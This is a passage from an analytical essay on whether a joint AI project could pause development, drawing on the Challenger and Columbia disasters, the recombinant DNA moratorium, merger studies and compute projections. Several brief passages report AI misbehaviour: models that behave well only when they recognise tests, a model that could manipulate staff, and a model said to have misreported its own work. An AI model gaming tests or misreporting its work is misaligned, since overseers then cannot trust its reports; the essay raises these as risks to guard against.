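The Space Shuttle was the only American spacecraft that could carry people, so NASA could postpone a flight without another agency taking its place. But the Shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, and NASA had promised Congress and its customers a cheap, routine service. NASA planned to go from nine flights in 1985 to 15 in 1986 and 24 a year by 1990.

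In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that even nine flights had strained the system. Budget cuts had taken $83 million from the $285 million the programme needed for spare parts. Before Challenger's last flight, mechanics had to take 45 of about 300 required parts from other Shuttles. Some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch on January 6.

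The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had known since 1982 that a failure of this joint could destroy a shuttle. In July 1985 it imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until the problem was resolved or the constraint was waived. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

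The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. After NASA managers challenged the data, Thiokol's managers talked privately for about half an hour and then recommended launching, in the Commission's view "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that his side had ended up trying to prove that the seals would fail and had been unable to do so.

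NASA had called off a launch the day before because of strong crosswinds, for which it had an agreed limit. It had no such limit for the temperature of the seals, so the same managers, under the same pressure, launched despite the cold. The launch director testified that he would have expected the launch criteria to include a temperature limit, and that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' advice.

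The Commission looked for evidence that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch that day and found none. The pressure came from the flight rate that NASA had promised years earlier.

### Columbia

NASA had even less competition by January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing another crew of seven.

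The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam. But pieces came off on most flights, and the Shuttles kept landing safely. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had good pictures. Shortly before Columbia's last flight, NASA's safety office put the chance that this part would not lose foam again at 99%. The office had miscounted the earlier losses and included a similar part on the other side of the tank, which had never lost any foam.

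In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA had formally classified every earlier foam loss it had noticed from the same part as an anomaly, which it had to resolve or explain before the next flight. This time managers only asked for a study, and they let its deadline slip until two more missions had flown, the second of which was Columbia's.

The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had told the White House and Congress that it would launch an important section on February 19, 2004. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. By December 2002, managers thought the section was more likely to launch one or two months after the target date, but they kept the target.

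Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure while the workers all reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The Board agreed with the workers. The leaders of a joint AI project could likewise be sincere but mistaken in telling its member governments that nobody was rushing.

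After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia, managers declined to request pictures of the wing while it was in orbit. In 1988, when debris had struck Atlantis, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the damage. Much of the managers' interest in Columbia's foam was about the next flight, because an unresolved problem could have delayed it.

### The biologists who stopped

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They asked laboratories around the world to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses.

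The researchers worked for rival universities and competed for discoveries, but no one is known to have violated the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. They continued to rule out the most hazardous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

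Waiting was fairly easy for these scientists. The pause lasted only about seven months and left most of biology untouched, few laboratories could do the experiments, and little money was at stake until the first genetic engineering companies appeared. In 1977, soon after the new rules were introduced, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the Institutes had not yet certified. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was secretly starting to use genetic engineering for biological weapons. The moratorium shows that separate developers can stop together for a short time, but that such an agreement does little about an outsider who hides its work.

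### What decided each case

| Case | Who could order a halt? | Was there a trigger beforehand? | How clear was the evidence? | What did the sponsors want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project from late 1944 | The president and a few officials | No | Clear that Germany had no bomb | A weapon for the war with Japan |
| Windscale | Its managers and the government | Not for halting production | Unclear, with too few instruments | A hydrogen bomb before a test ban |
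| Challenger | NASA managers | Yes, but one manager could waive it | Disputed | More flights, on time |
| Columbia | NASA managers | Yes, but they had stopped enforcing it | Disputed, and they declined to get more | A space station milestone |
| Recombinant DNA | Each laboratory | Yes, a list of experiments | Mostly speculation | Useful research that the public would accept |

Clear evidence was not enough to stop a project. The biologists stopped on the weakest evidence in the table, while the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders had learned beyond reasonable doubt that Germany was out of the race. This difference fits what the sponsors wanted, since a halt would have defeated the purpose of the Manhattan Project, whereas the biologists' halt postponed only a small part of their work.

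Within a single project, clear evidence and fixed triggers for stopping did matter. In mid-2002, NASA grounded the Shuttle fleet after finding cracks in fuel-line parts, even though this used up its remaining schedule margin. NASA stopped for cracks and crosswinds but not for cold seals or falling foam, whose danger was a matter of opinion. Triggers also failed when the people who had to meet the schedule could waive or reinterpret them.

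A handful of cases can't show how often projects without rivals stop. Historians write about projects that changed the world or went badly wrong, and a project that stopped in time leaves little to investigate. Official inquiries have a similar bias. By the time Columbia was lost, 111 Shuttle missions had returned their crews safely, and the inquiries studied those missions mainly for clues to the losses of Challenger and Columbia. If most of the safe missions were under just as much pressure, pressure explains less about the two losses than the inquiries suggest.

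Governments can cancel large projects despite sunk costs or foreign rivals. The US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, although Europe and the Soviet Union were building their own. In 1993 it canceled a giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending about $2 billion. But Congress had lost interest in paying for these projects, whereas the sponsors of a joint AI project might still badly want its product when its researchers first ask for a pause.

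### A pause inside a joint AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse worked out how a single AGI project run by the US government could stop in time, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Her rules would work like this:

1. The project sets risk thresholds in advance, such as a model's ability to guide an amateur through making and using a bioweapon. It halts development or deployment at these points until it has effective safeguards.
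2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run by going to one designated person, who has no contact with the model and so can't be manipulated by it.
3. The employee justifies the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later.
4. Before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before giving a model more access, the developers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.
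5. The board, made up mostly of technical experts with powers set by Congress, must approve the step by a supermajority.

These rules address several of the failures at NASA. Mulloy and his superior could keep the engineers' objections from the top officials, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse would send warnings to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team. Developers would have to prove that continuing was safe, while Thiokol's engineers had been made to prove that a launch was dangerous. If the board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, any two could prevent the next step. A separate team would estimate the risk, and another would track foreign progress, so that the people building AGI couldn't exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

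The weakest part is the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and that models may behave well in tests only because they recognise them as tests. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If the project followed her rules strictly, it might stop for a long time just as its sponsors expected results. The easiest way to avoid this would be to accept a weaker safety case, then a slightly weaker one for the next model, much as NASA came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle.

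False alarms would make this more tempting. Suppose one warning in ten is real and each halt lasts three months. There is a 73% chance that the first three warnings would all be false, in which case the project would have lost nine months to false alarms. Its governors might reasonably start to doubt the fourth warning. If one of four separate companies stopped for a false alarm, the other three would carry on, so the public would barely notice. In an exclusive project, the same halt would delay the benefits for everyone, and politicians would have to explain why.

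A single project still has an advantage because it can apply one set of thresholds without worrying that the least careful company will win, and one decision can stop all of its members. Separate companies have to trust each other or accept a common limit. They delayed some models and training in 2026, but only briefly. The biologists paused for seven months without a merger, but they had far less to lose than an AI company has. Even a single project could wait only as long as its lead over outsiders allowed, and Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of a foreign rival could lead it to tolerate a risk of catastrophe.

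A single decision could also keep every member going. Employees who objected would have no rival to join, and Rotblat's resignation did not slow the Manhattan Project. Much would depend on the voting rules. Under MacAskill's design, the United States would have enough votes to settle ordinary matters. If the founders treated the start of a new training run as an ordinary matter, the United States could approve it alone, and the other countries would have to accept it or use their kill switch. They might hesitate to take such a drastic step over an ambiguous test result.

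The founders could make a pause easier by guaranteeing the project's budget while it is stopped, promising no date for AGI, and letting only people outside its management waive a threshold. They would have to agree on this at the start, because by the first serious warning the project would have a schedule and its sponsors would have told the public what to expect.

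## Studies of whether research improves when talent and compute are pooled

A pause makes AI safer only if researchers learn something during it. Supporters of a joint project expect them to learn faster once they share colleagues, models and chips. The closest evidence, from studies of inventors, scientists and drug companies, suggests that researchers benefit from working near others in their field but often become less productive when another company buys their employer.

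### A small and scattered field

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. These figures come from a rough count based on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical researchers. If the field has kept growing at 21% a year, the rate that best fits the data, it now has a little over 700 technical researchers. The true number may be higher, because the count leaves out company staff who work on safety only some of the time.

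The 600 people worked at 67 organisations, an average of nine each. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore leave out most safety organisations, but would bring together many of the researchers with the best access to frontier models.

Companies can also add alignment researchers without merging. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects, almost as many people as the whole field gains in a typical year. These employees may need time to learn the subject, but so would many of the engineers a joint project moved to alignment.

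Access to models is harder to get. The studies of safety training and readable reasoning by Huang, Sun, Anwar and their colleagues all used models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can send prompts to a company's best model, but they can't retrain it or examine its internal calculations without permission.

Compute limits some projects much more than others. The safety-training studies needed between eight and about a thousand chips, so small groups can run some useful experiments, but not experiments on how to train a frontier model safely. Published studies can't show how many experiments researchers abandoned for lack of chips.

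### Clusters and team size

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors in the United States. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in that field. Inventors who moved to a city with many others in their field produced considerably more and better patents. Moretti compared the same people before and after they moved, so the gain isn't just because better inventors live in larger clusters.

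However, a cluster here means a city rather than a company, so researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco, may already get much of this benefit. A joint project that spread its laboratories across its member countries might even lose some of it.

Larger teams are a different matter from larger clusters, and researchers disagree about whether they produce more original work. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper without citing the earlier work it built on:

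Disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references.

The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* reports that work became less disruptive with each additional team member. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams more often used older, less popular ideas. Evans advised funders to support many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", which is nearly the opposite of pooling.

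Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that this result is largely a measurement error. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list automatically lowers the index. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, and each of its references is cited by one of those ten and by ten other papers. With one reference, the paper scores (9 − 1) / 20, or 0.4. With five references, each cited by different papers, it scores (5 − 5) / 60, or zero, although it is no less original.

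Huang and Xie avoided this problem by scoring each paper against one reference at a time and averaging the results, which gives 0.4 in both cases. Across 47 million papers, the average score was 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Their score also ranked a Nobel Prize-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the older index. But a paper can score high just by being cited much more often than its references, as prize-winning papers usually are, so the measure may partly reflect popularity.

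Before this, Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original finding. After adjusting for the length of reference lists, they still found that small teams were more disruptive, but only when citations were counted over more than about ten years. Over five years, large teams seemed more disruptive. When Huang and Xie made the reference lists equally long, they found that large teams had the advantage over every period from two to 30 years. The small-team advantage now looks doubtful. If Lin and colleagues are right, the best ideas of small teams take a decade or more to gain recognition, which may be too late to help align the first very powerful AI.

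We can't infer much about a merger from either result, because a project with a thousand researchers can still divide them into teams of five. Huang and Xie also don't claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive. Large teams may simply have more money or choose different topics.

### What happens to researchers after a merger

Drug companies, like AI companies, depend on specialised researchers and spend heavily on projects that often fail. In *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation*, Ornaghi and Cassi used European patent records to follow inventors whose employers were bought in more than 500 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. They compared these inventors with others who had similar careers at companies that were not bought.

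| What the inventor did after the acquisition | Increase in likelihood | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped patenting | 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points | About 2 patents, over 30% of expected output |
| Moved to another company | 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points | About 2 patents, or 30% |
| Stayed | – | Almost 1 patent, or 11% |

The most productive inventors are normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but most of this difference disappeared after an acquisition. Patent records don't show why someone stops, so some of those who stopped may have retired or taken management jobs.

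As a rough estimate for AI, consider a merger that affects 200 safety researchers. At the rates in the table, 15 to 35 more of them than usual would give up research, and the rest would produce 11% less. Total output would fall by 18% to 27%, so pooling would have to make each remaining researcher 22% to 36% more productive to make up the loss. This estimate leaves out people who move to a competitor, because an exclusive project would have no competitors. It may be too pessimistic, since Ornaghi and Cassi studied only the companies that were bought, and the buyers' own inventors may have fared better.

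How companies merge probably matters a great deal. After Glaxo bought Wellcome, it closed a British research site with about 1,500 staff and lost more talent than it had expected. A joint project could leave existing laboratories where they are. Ornaghi and Cassi found that inventors who worked with colleagues from the buying company had only a small, temporary drop in output, although these inventors had been more productive to begin with.

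A joint project should start well before takeoff, because a merger during takeoff could disrupt alignment research when it is most urgent. The inventors who stayed after the acquisition were still producing less five years later, and the takeoff period in Gan's three-way race lasts only 18 months.

Studies of whole companies mostly agree with these results. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that research spending and patents fell substantially at merged European drug companies and also at their rivals. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) put the drop in patents at more than 40% for the merged companies and 25% for the rivals, though Ornaghi and Cassi cite a 30% drop from the same study. The decline was mainly in fields where both companies already worked. Frontier AI developers work on very similar problems, so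 they look more like these merged companies than like companies with complementary skills.

Not every merger had this effect. Haucap and Stiebale also describe a study of hard disk makers, in which innovation increased after the industry shrank from five companies to three. They cite evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic that competition pushed drug developers towards quick but less promising projects. A joint project without close rivals might be more patient with research that takes years.

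Some of the decline after drug mergers was deliberate. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were meant to shut down a competing drug project. Supporters of a joint project might welcome a similar decline in research on making models more capable. But managers could also close an alignment project because it duplicated one they preferred, which would be a loss if the preferred project failed.

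Size itself may be an advantage. *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996) found that larger drug discovery efforts were more productive, partly because they ran varied projects and knowledge from one helped others. This is the best evidence in this section for pooling, but it concerns companies that were already large. A joint project might go through several bad years before it gained the same benefit.

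Patents and citations are also poor measures of progress in alignment. If a merger made researchers publish less but check their results more carefully, it would look like a failure in these studies. A bad merger may delay a new drug by a few years, but an alignment method may be useless if it arrives after the system it was meant for. Alignment methods are also harder to test. Clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works, whereas an alignment method may pass every test until a model becomes capable enough to defeat it.

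### Five approaches or one

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, if any. Economists have studied similar problems since at least 1959, when Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* examined when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs. Nelson favoured this when the advance sought was large, the best design was very uncertain and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

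In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recounts an example Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once and finishes the best one.

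| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 58 |
| Two | 88 | 51 |
| Three | 91 | 46 |
| Four | 96 | 44 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice. Scherer notes that trying up to three designs one after another would cost only $80 million but take 66 months. A developer with a long lead could try designs one at a time, while one with a close rival would need to try several at once.

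Suppose researchers have 100 units of staff and compute for alignment. They could split them equally among five approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, or put everything into one. If the five approaches fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To match that, putting everything into one approach would have to more than triple its chance of success, from 20% to 67%.

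The advantage shrinks if the approaches share a weakness, such as the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose the approaches all succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the other half. The correlation between any two is then 0.5. The chance of at least one success is 20% when they succeed or fail together and 67% when they are independent, which averages to 44%.

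The advantage can disappear if an approach needs a minimum scale. The table assumes that resources beyond the minimum don't improve an approach's chances.

| Assumption | Five approaches | Two approaches | One approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 67% | 36% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 44% | 28% | 20% |
| Complete correlation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Independent, but each needs 40 units | 0% | 36% | 20% |

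The last row gives the clearest reason to merge. Five companies with 20 units each could not make any approach work, but a joint project would have enough for two. It still shouldn't put everything into one approach. Training a frontier-scale model by a new method may well need that many units, but experiments on small models don't.

One organisation can pursue several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did. It began with five ways of producing material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, spinning uranium in centrifuges looked like one of the best methods, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant within a year. If it had chosen a single method at the start, it might have chosen that one.

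But alignment differs from aircraft design in two ways that change the calculation. First, the Air Force needed only one good fighter, whereas one aligned AI system does little good if other developers build unaligned ones. If the five companies kept their methods secret, the chance that all five had one that worked would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five adopted any method that worked for one of them, the chance would be 67%. In this example, sharing results matters far more than having one employer.

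Second, test flights reveal bad aircraft more reliably than current tests reveal badly aligned models. If each approach has an 80% chance of failing, and a failed approach has a 10% chance of passing its tests, the chance that at least one flawed approach looks safe is 8% with one approach and 34% with five. Researchers who try many approaches therefore also need better ways to check them.

### What separate companies can already share

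Companies can share some alignment work by publishing it. For example, Anthropic described how it made its safety filters cheaper, and any competitor can try the same method. Other work, such as testing an unreleased model, requires direct cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of direct cooperation, including joint testing, incident reports, shared compute and jointly built models for safety tests.

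Separate AI companies already cooperate on some safety work. In a 2025 pilot exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment. Testing by another company can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, because its researchers may have trained the model and designed the tests with the same assumptions. A merged company would find it harder to get an independent check.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that pays for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information. Felstead notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other.

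The table compares what each arrangement could provide.

| What researchers need | Publication | Cooperation | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that work | Yes, if the company publishes them | Yes | Yes |
| Failures and near misses | Rarely | Yes, if companies trust each other | Yes, within the project |
| An outside test of a model | Only after release | Yes | Only if the project keeps separate teams or invites outsiders |
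| Access to unreleased models | No | For agreed tests | Yes, if security rules allow it |
| Compute for a very large experiment | No | By contract | Yes |
| Power to make everyone use a method | No | Only if companies agree to be bound | Yes, for members |

A merger would add the most in the last three rows. Access to the best model would give the leading companies' own researchers a model only a few months more advanced than their own. Outside researchers who now rely on downloadable models would gain more from access, but a merger wouldn't automatically give it to them. Companies could also open their models to outsiders without merging.

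Companies may hesitate to cooperate because they fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices or divide up markets. Felstead thinks this fear can deter useful work even if it has little legal basis, and suggests new legislation or clearer guidance from regulators. The fear is a weak reason to prefer a merger, since a merger of the leading companies would also need the government's permission. A government willing to allow the merger could more easily allow joint safety tests.

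A more serious limit on cooperation is that a company may reveal how it made an unreleased model so capable if it lets a competitor's researchers study it. The company can hide the most sensitive details, but then the researchers may not find out why the model misbehaves. Members of a joint project would have less to lose by being open, as long as they didn't expect to compete again later. The project's secrets would still attract spies, so it might have to restrict its own researchers' access.

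### When AI does the research

If AI systems do most alignment research, the number of human researchers matters less and the compute to run these systems matters more. AI systems could do much of the work in studies like that of Sun and colleagues, where automatic tests measure both safety and reasoning ability. In these studies, a company with more chips can try more methods.

Compute is less clearly the main constraint on research when people have to judge the results. A model that misreports its own work, as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra did, would make a poor alignment researcher because people would have to check its experiments before relying on them. The need for human review could then limit progress no matter how many chips the developer had.

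As a hypothetical example of when pooling would help, suppose 1,000 chips produce ten research results a week and one reviewer can check four.

| | Chips | Results produced | Reviewers | Results they can check | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40,000 | 400 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 100 | 75 | 300 | 100 |
| A and B merged | 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

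Merging doubles the companies' combined output from 200 to 400 usable results only because Company A has too few reviewers and Company B has too few chips. If each had started with 25,000 chips and 50 reviewers, they would have produced 400 usable results in total whether or not they merged.

Company A could achieve the same gain by renting 20,000 chips to Company B. It might refuse, because B could secretly use them to build a stronger model and overtake it. A merger would remove that worry, and so would a contract that let A check how B was using the chips.

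Pooling doesn't create any compute. If four companies each use 5% of their chips for safety, merging them and keeping the share at 5% leaves the total unchanged. They could double the total without merging if each raised its share to 10%. A joint project would increase the compute used for safety only if its governors chose a larger share than competing companies would.

Developers could also let AI models check each other's work, which would make compute the main constraint again. But a model may overlook the same flaws as the model that did the research, particularly if both came from the same training. This is another form of the correlated failures problem, since five approaches developed by a single AI researcher may all share its mistakes. Separate companies have models with different training, and their 2025 exercise was a small step towards using one to check another. A joint project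 would have good reason to keep several separately trained models, even though training them would use some of the pooled compute.

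## Projections of how far pooled compute would speed up AI

A joint project could use its chips to train stronger models as well as for safety research, so pooling them might bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Even if a merger added no chips to the world's total, it would let the project build models that no member could have built alone.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers had in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

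| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. This was probably less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at roughly 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install. A project that could take over every chip would have had seven to nine times OpenAI's compute, though many of those chips were used for other work, such as selecting what Instagram users see.

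OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so a merger of the two would mostly pool rental contracts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that its suppliers, some of which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A government-backed project could probably get firmer promises from suppliers.

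All of these holdings are growing fast. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling, while the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's report on its amended prospectus, *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026).

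Developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have about 80% within five years. A merger would then be one of the few ways to keep a single project's compute growing at its recent rate.

### What a national project could train

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, considered a US government project that pooled the country's private AI compute. The project would spend the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They projected that by the end of 2027 it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the trend. The run would use 27 million H100-equivalents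 for 100 days and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City does on average.

Little of this acceleration comes from government money. Berg and Ho found that American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as the Apollo-sized budget would provide. Putting their chips under one organisation would alone give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The rest of the acceleration seems to come mainly from using nearly all the chips for a single run, which would leave very few for experiments or customers during those 100 days.

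Competing companies have since approached the scale of this imagined project. Epoch AI expected world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year. OpenAI alone has forecast more than ten gigawatts of capacity in 2027. A government that contributed the Apollo-sized budget would now be one of several large investors, so a national project would differ from today's industry mainly by consolidating it.

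Developers also wouldn't start a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's as soon as they had the chips, because they first test new methods at intermediate sizes. Berg and Ho suggest that such steps are partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. They also warn that a project buying so many chips could push up prices, and that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt such a project, could cut off the supply.

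### A calculation for three equal developers

The calculations below apply Gan's formula for arrival dates to a merger that pools compute, a case he doesn't model but the formula can handle. In the race he models, three equal developers each use 50% of their compute to make models more capable, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The 50% share is realistic, since OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

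Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it, so doubling the pace takes four times the compute. He did not estimate this from data. Returns probably do diminish to some extent, because researchers try their most promising experiments first and can't start some experiments until others have finished.

Let R be the project's research compute, measured against that of one separate developer at the same date. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, follows from

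2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √R

For a separate developer, R is 1 and T is 18 months. If the three developers merge and keep their research share at 50%, R is 3. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.83/1.73, or 2.06, and T is about 12.5 months. Pooling the same chips would therefore end takeoff about five and a half months earlier.

To keep the takeoff period at 18 months, the merged project would have to cut its research share to about 17%, because 17% of three developers' compute is the same amount as 50% of one developer's. This figure holds however pace varies with compute. The 12.5-month estimate assumes that pace rises with the square root of compute. If pace rose in direct proportion to compute, takeoff would last 10.4 months, and if it rose only with the fourth root, takeoff would last 14.5 months.

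| Project | Research share | R | Takeoff period, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three separate developers | 50% | 1 | 18 |
| Merged | 50% | 3 | 12.5 |
| Merged, with ten times one developer's compute | 50% | 10 | 7.9 |
| Merged | 17% | 1 | 18 |
| Merged | 5% | 0.3 | 25 |
| Merged | 1% | 0.06 | 37 |

The project could also use the time it gained to pause. With a 50% share, it would be halfway through the takeoff period after about ten months, as measured by Gan's index of capability. It could then stop capability research for six months and still finish in 18 months. But its compute would keep growing during the pause, so the second half would take only about seven weeks, compared with almost three months for a separate developer. That would leave little time to test the last and most dangerous models.

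A merged project could move faster without being much less prepared, because it would pool safety compute too. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of the share of compute spent on it. If tripling the compute has the same effect as tripling the share, the merged project would learn about as much in 12.5 months as a separate developer learns in 17, which is slightly less than the separate developer would learn over an 18-month takeoff.

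The formula probably exaggerates the acceleration by treating each developer's research as separate. Real developers hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, and the more they already learn from one another, the less a merger adds. But the formula starts from the point when AI can automate AI engineering, and a merger several years earlier could also bring that point forward.

### What could cancel the acceleration

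Bureaucracy and a loss of independent ideas would both make each unit of compute less productive. In this example, a merged project with triple the compute would go no faster than the separate developers if its research became 42% less productive. A fall that large is possible, since Haucap and Stiebale found a drop of about that size in patents at merged drug companies.

The same loss could affect safety research, so slow progress caused by bad management isn't a sign of caution. It might also let an outsider catch up.

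Merged companies would have less fear of losing customers to a rival with more chips, so they might order fewer chips themselves. This weaker investment would take longer to have an effect. By November 2026, Anthropic had already committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure through 2045, according to 金融界. It expects to pay for this largely from sales and new investors. Forlini reported that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

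If the merger happened just before the takeoff period, lower investment in compute would hardly matter. Even with no new chips, a project with three developers' compute would finish in just over 18 months, about as long as the separate developers would take if their compute doubled every six months. If the merger happened years earlier, lower investment could outweigh the effect of pooling. For example, if each separate developer would have quadrupled its compute every year but the merged project only doubled its own, the project's threefold advantage over any one of them would disappear after 19 months.

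### Trading earlier AGI for control

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill favors deliberately speeding up AI development. He writes that he "would gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development, and he proposes training runs three or ten times the usual size to gain that control. Larger runs would also make companies want to work on the project.

He would start fairly soon, because raising enough money may become impossible. On his reading of the trend, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times as large would cost $10 trillion. Besides providing money, governments could promise to buy chips years ahead, commission power plants and waive planning rules that delay data centres.

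Epoch AI puts the growth of training runs at four- to fivefold a year, which allows a rough estimate of how much control this would give the project. A rival growing at that rate would take eight to ten months to match a run three times larger than its own, and 17 to 20 months to match one ten times larger. If the project waited that long, the next generation of models would arrive at about the same time as it would have without the project, but the project would have chosen at what point to pause. If it carried on instead, AGI would arrive sooner and there would be no extra time for safety.

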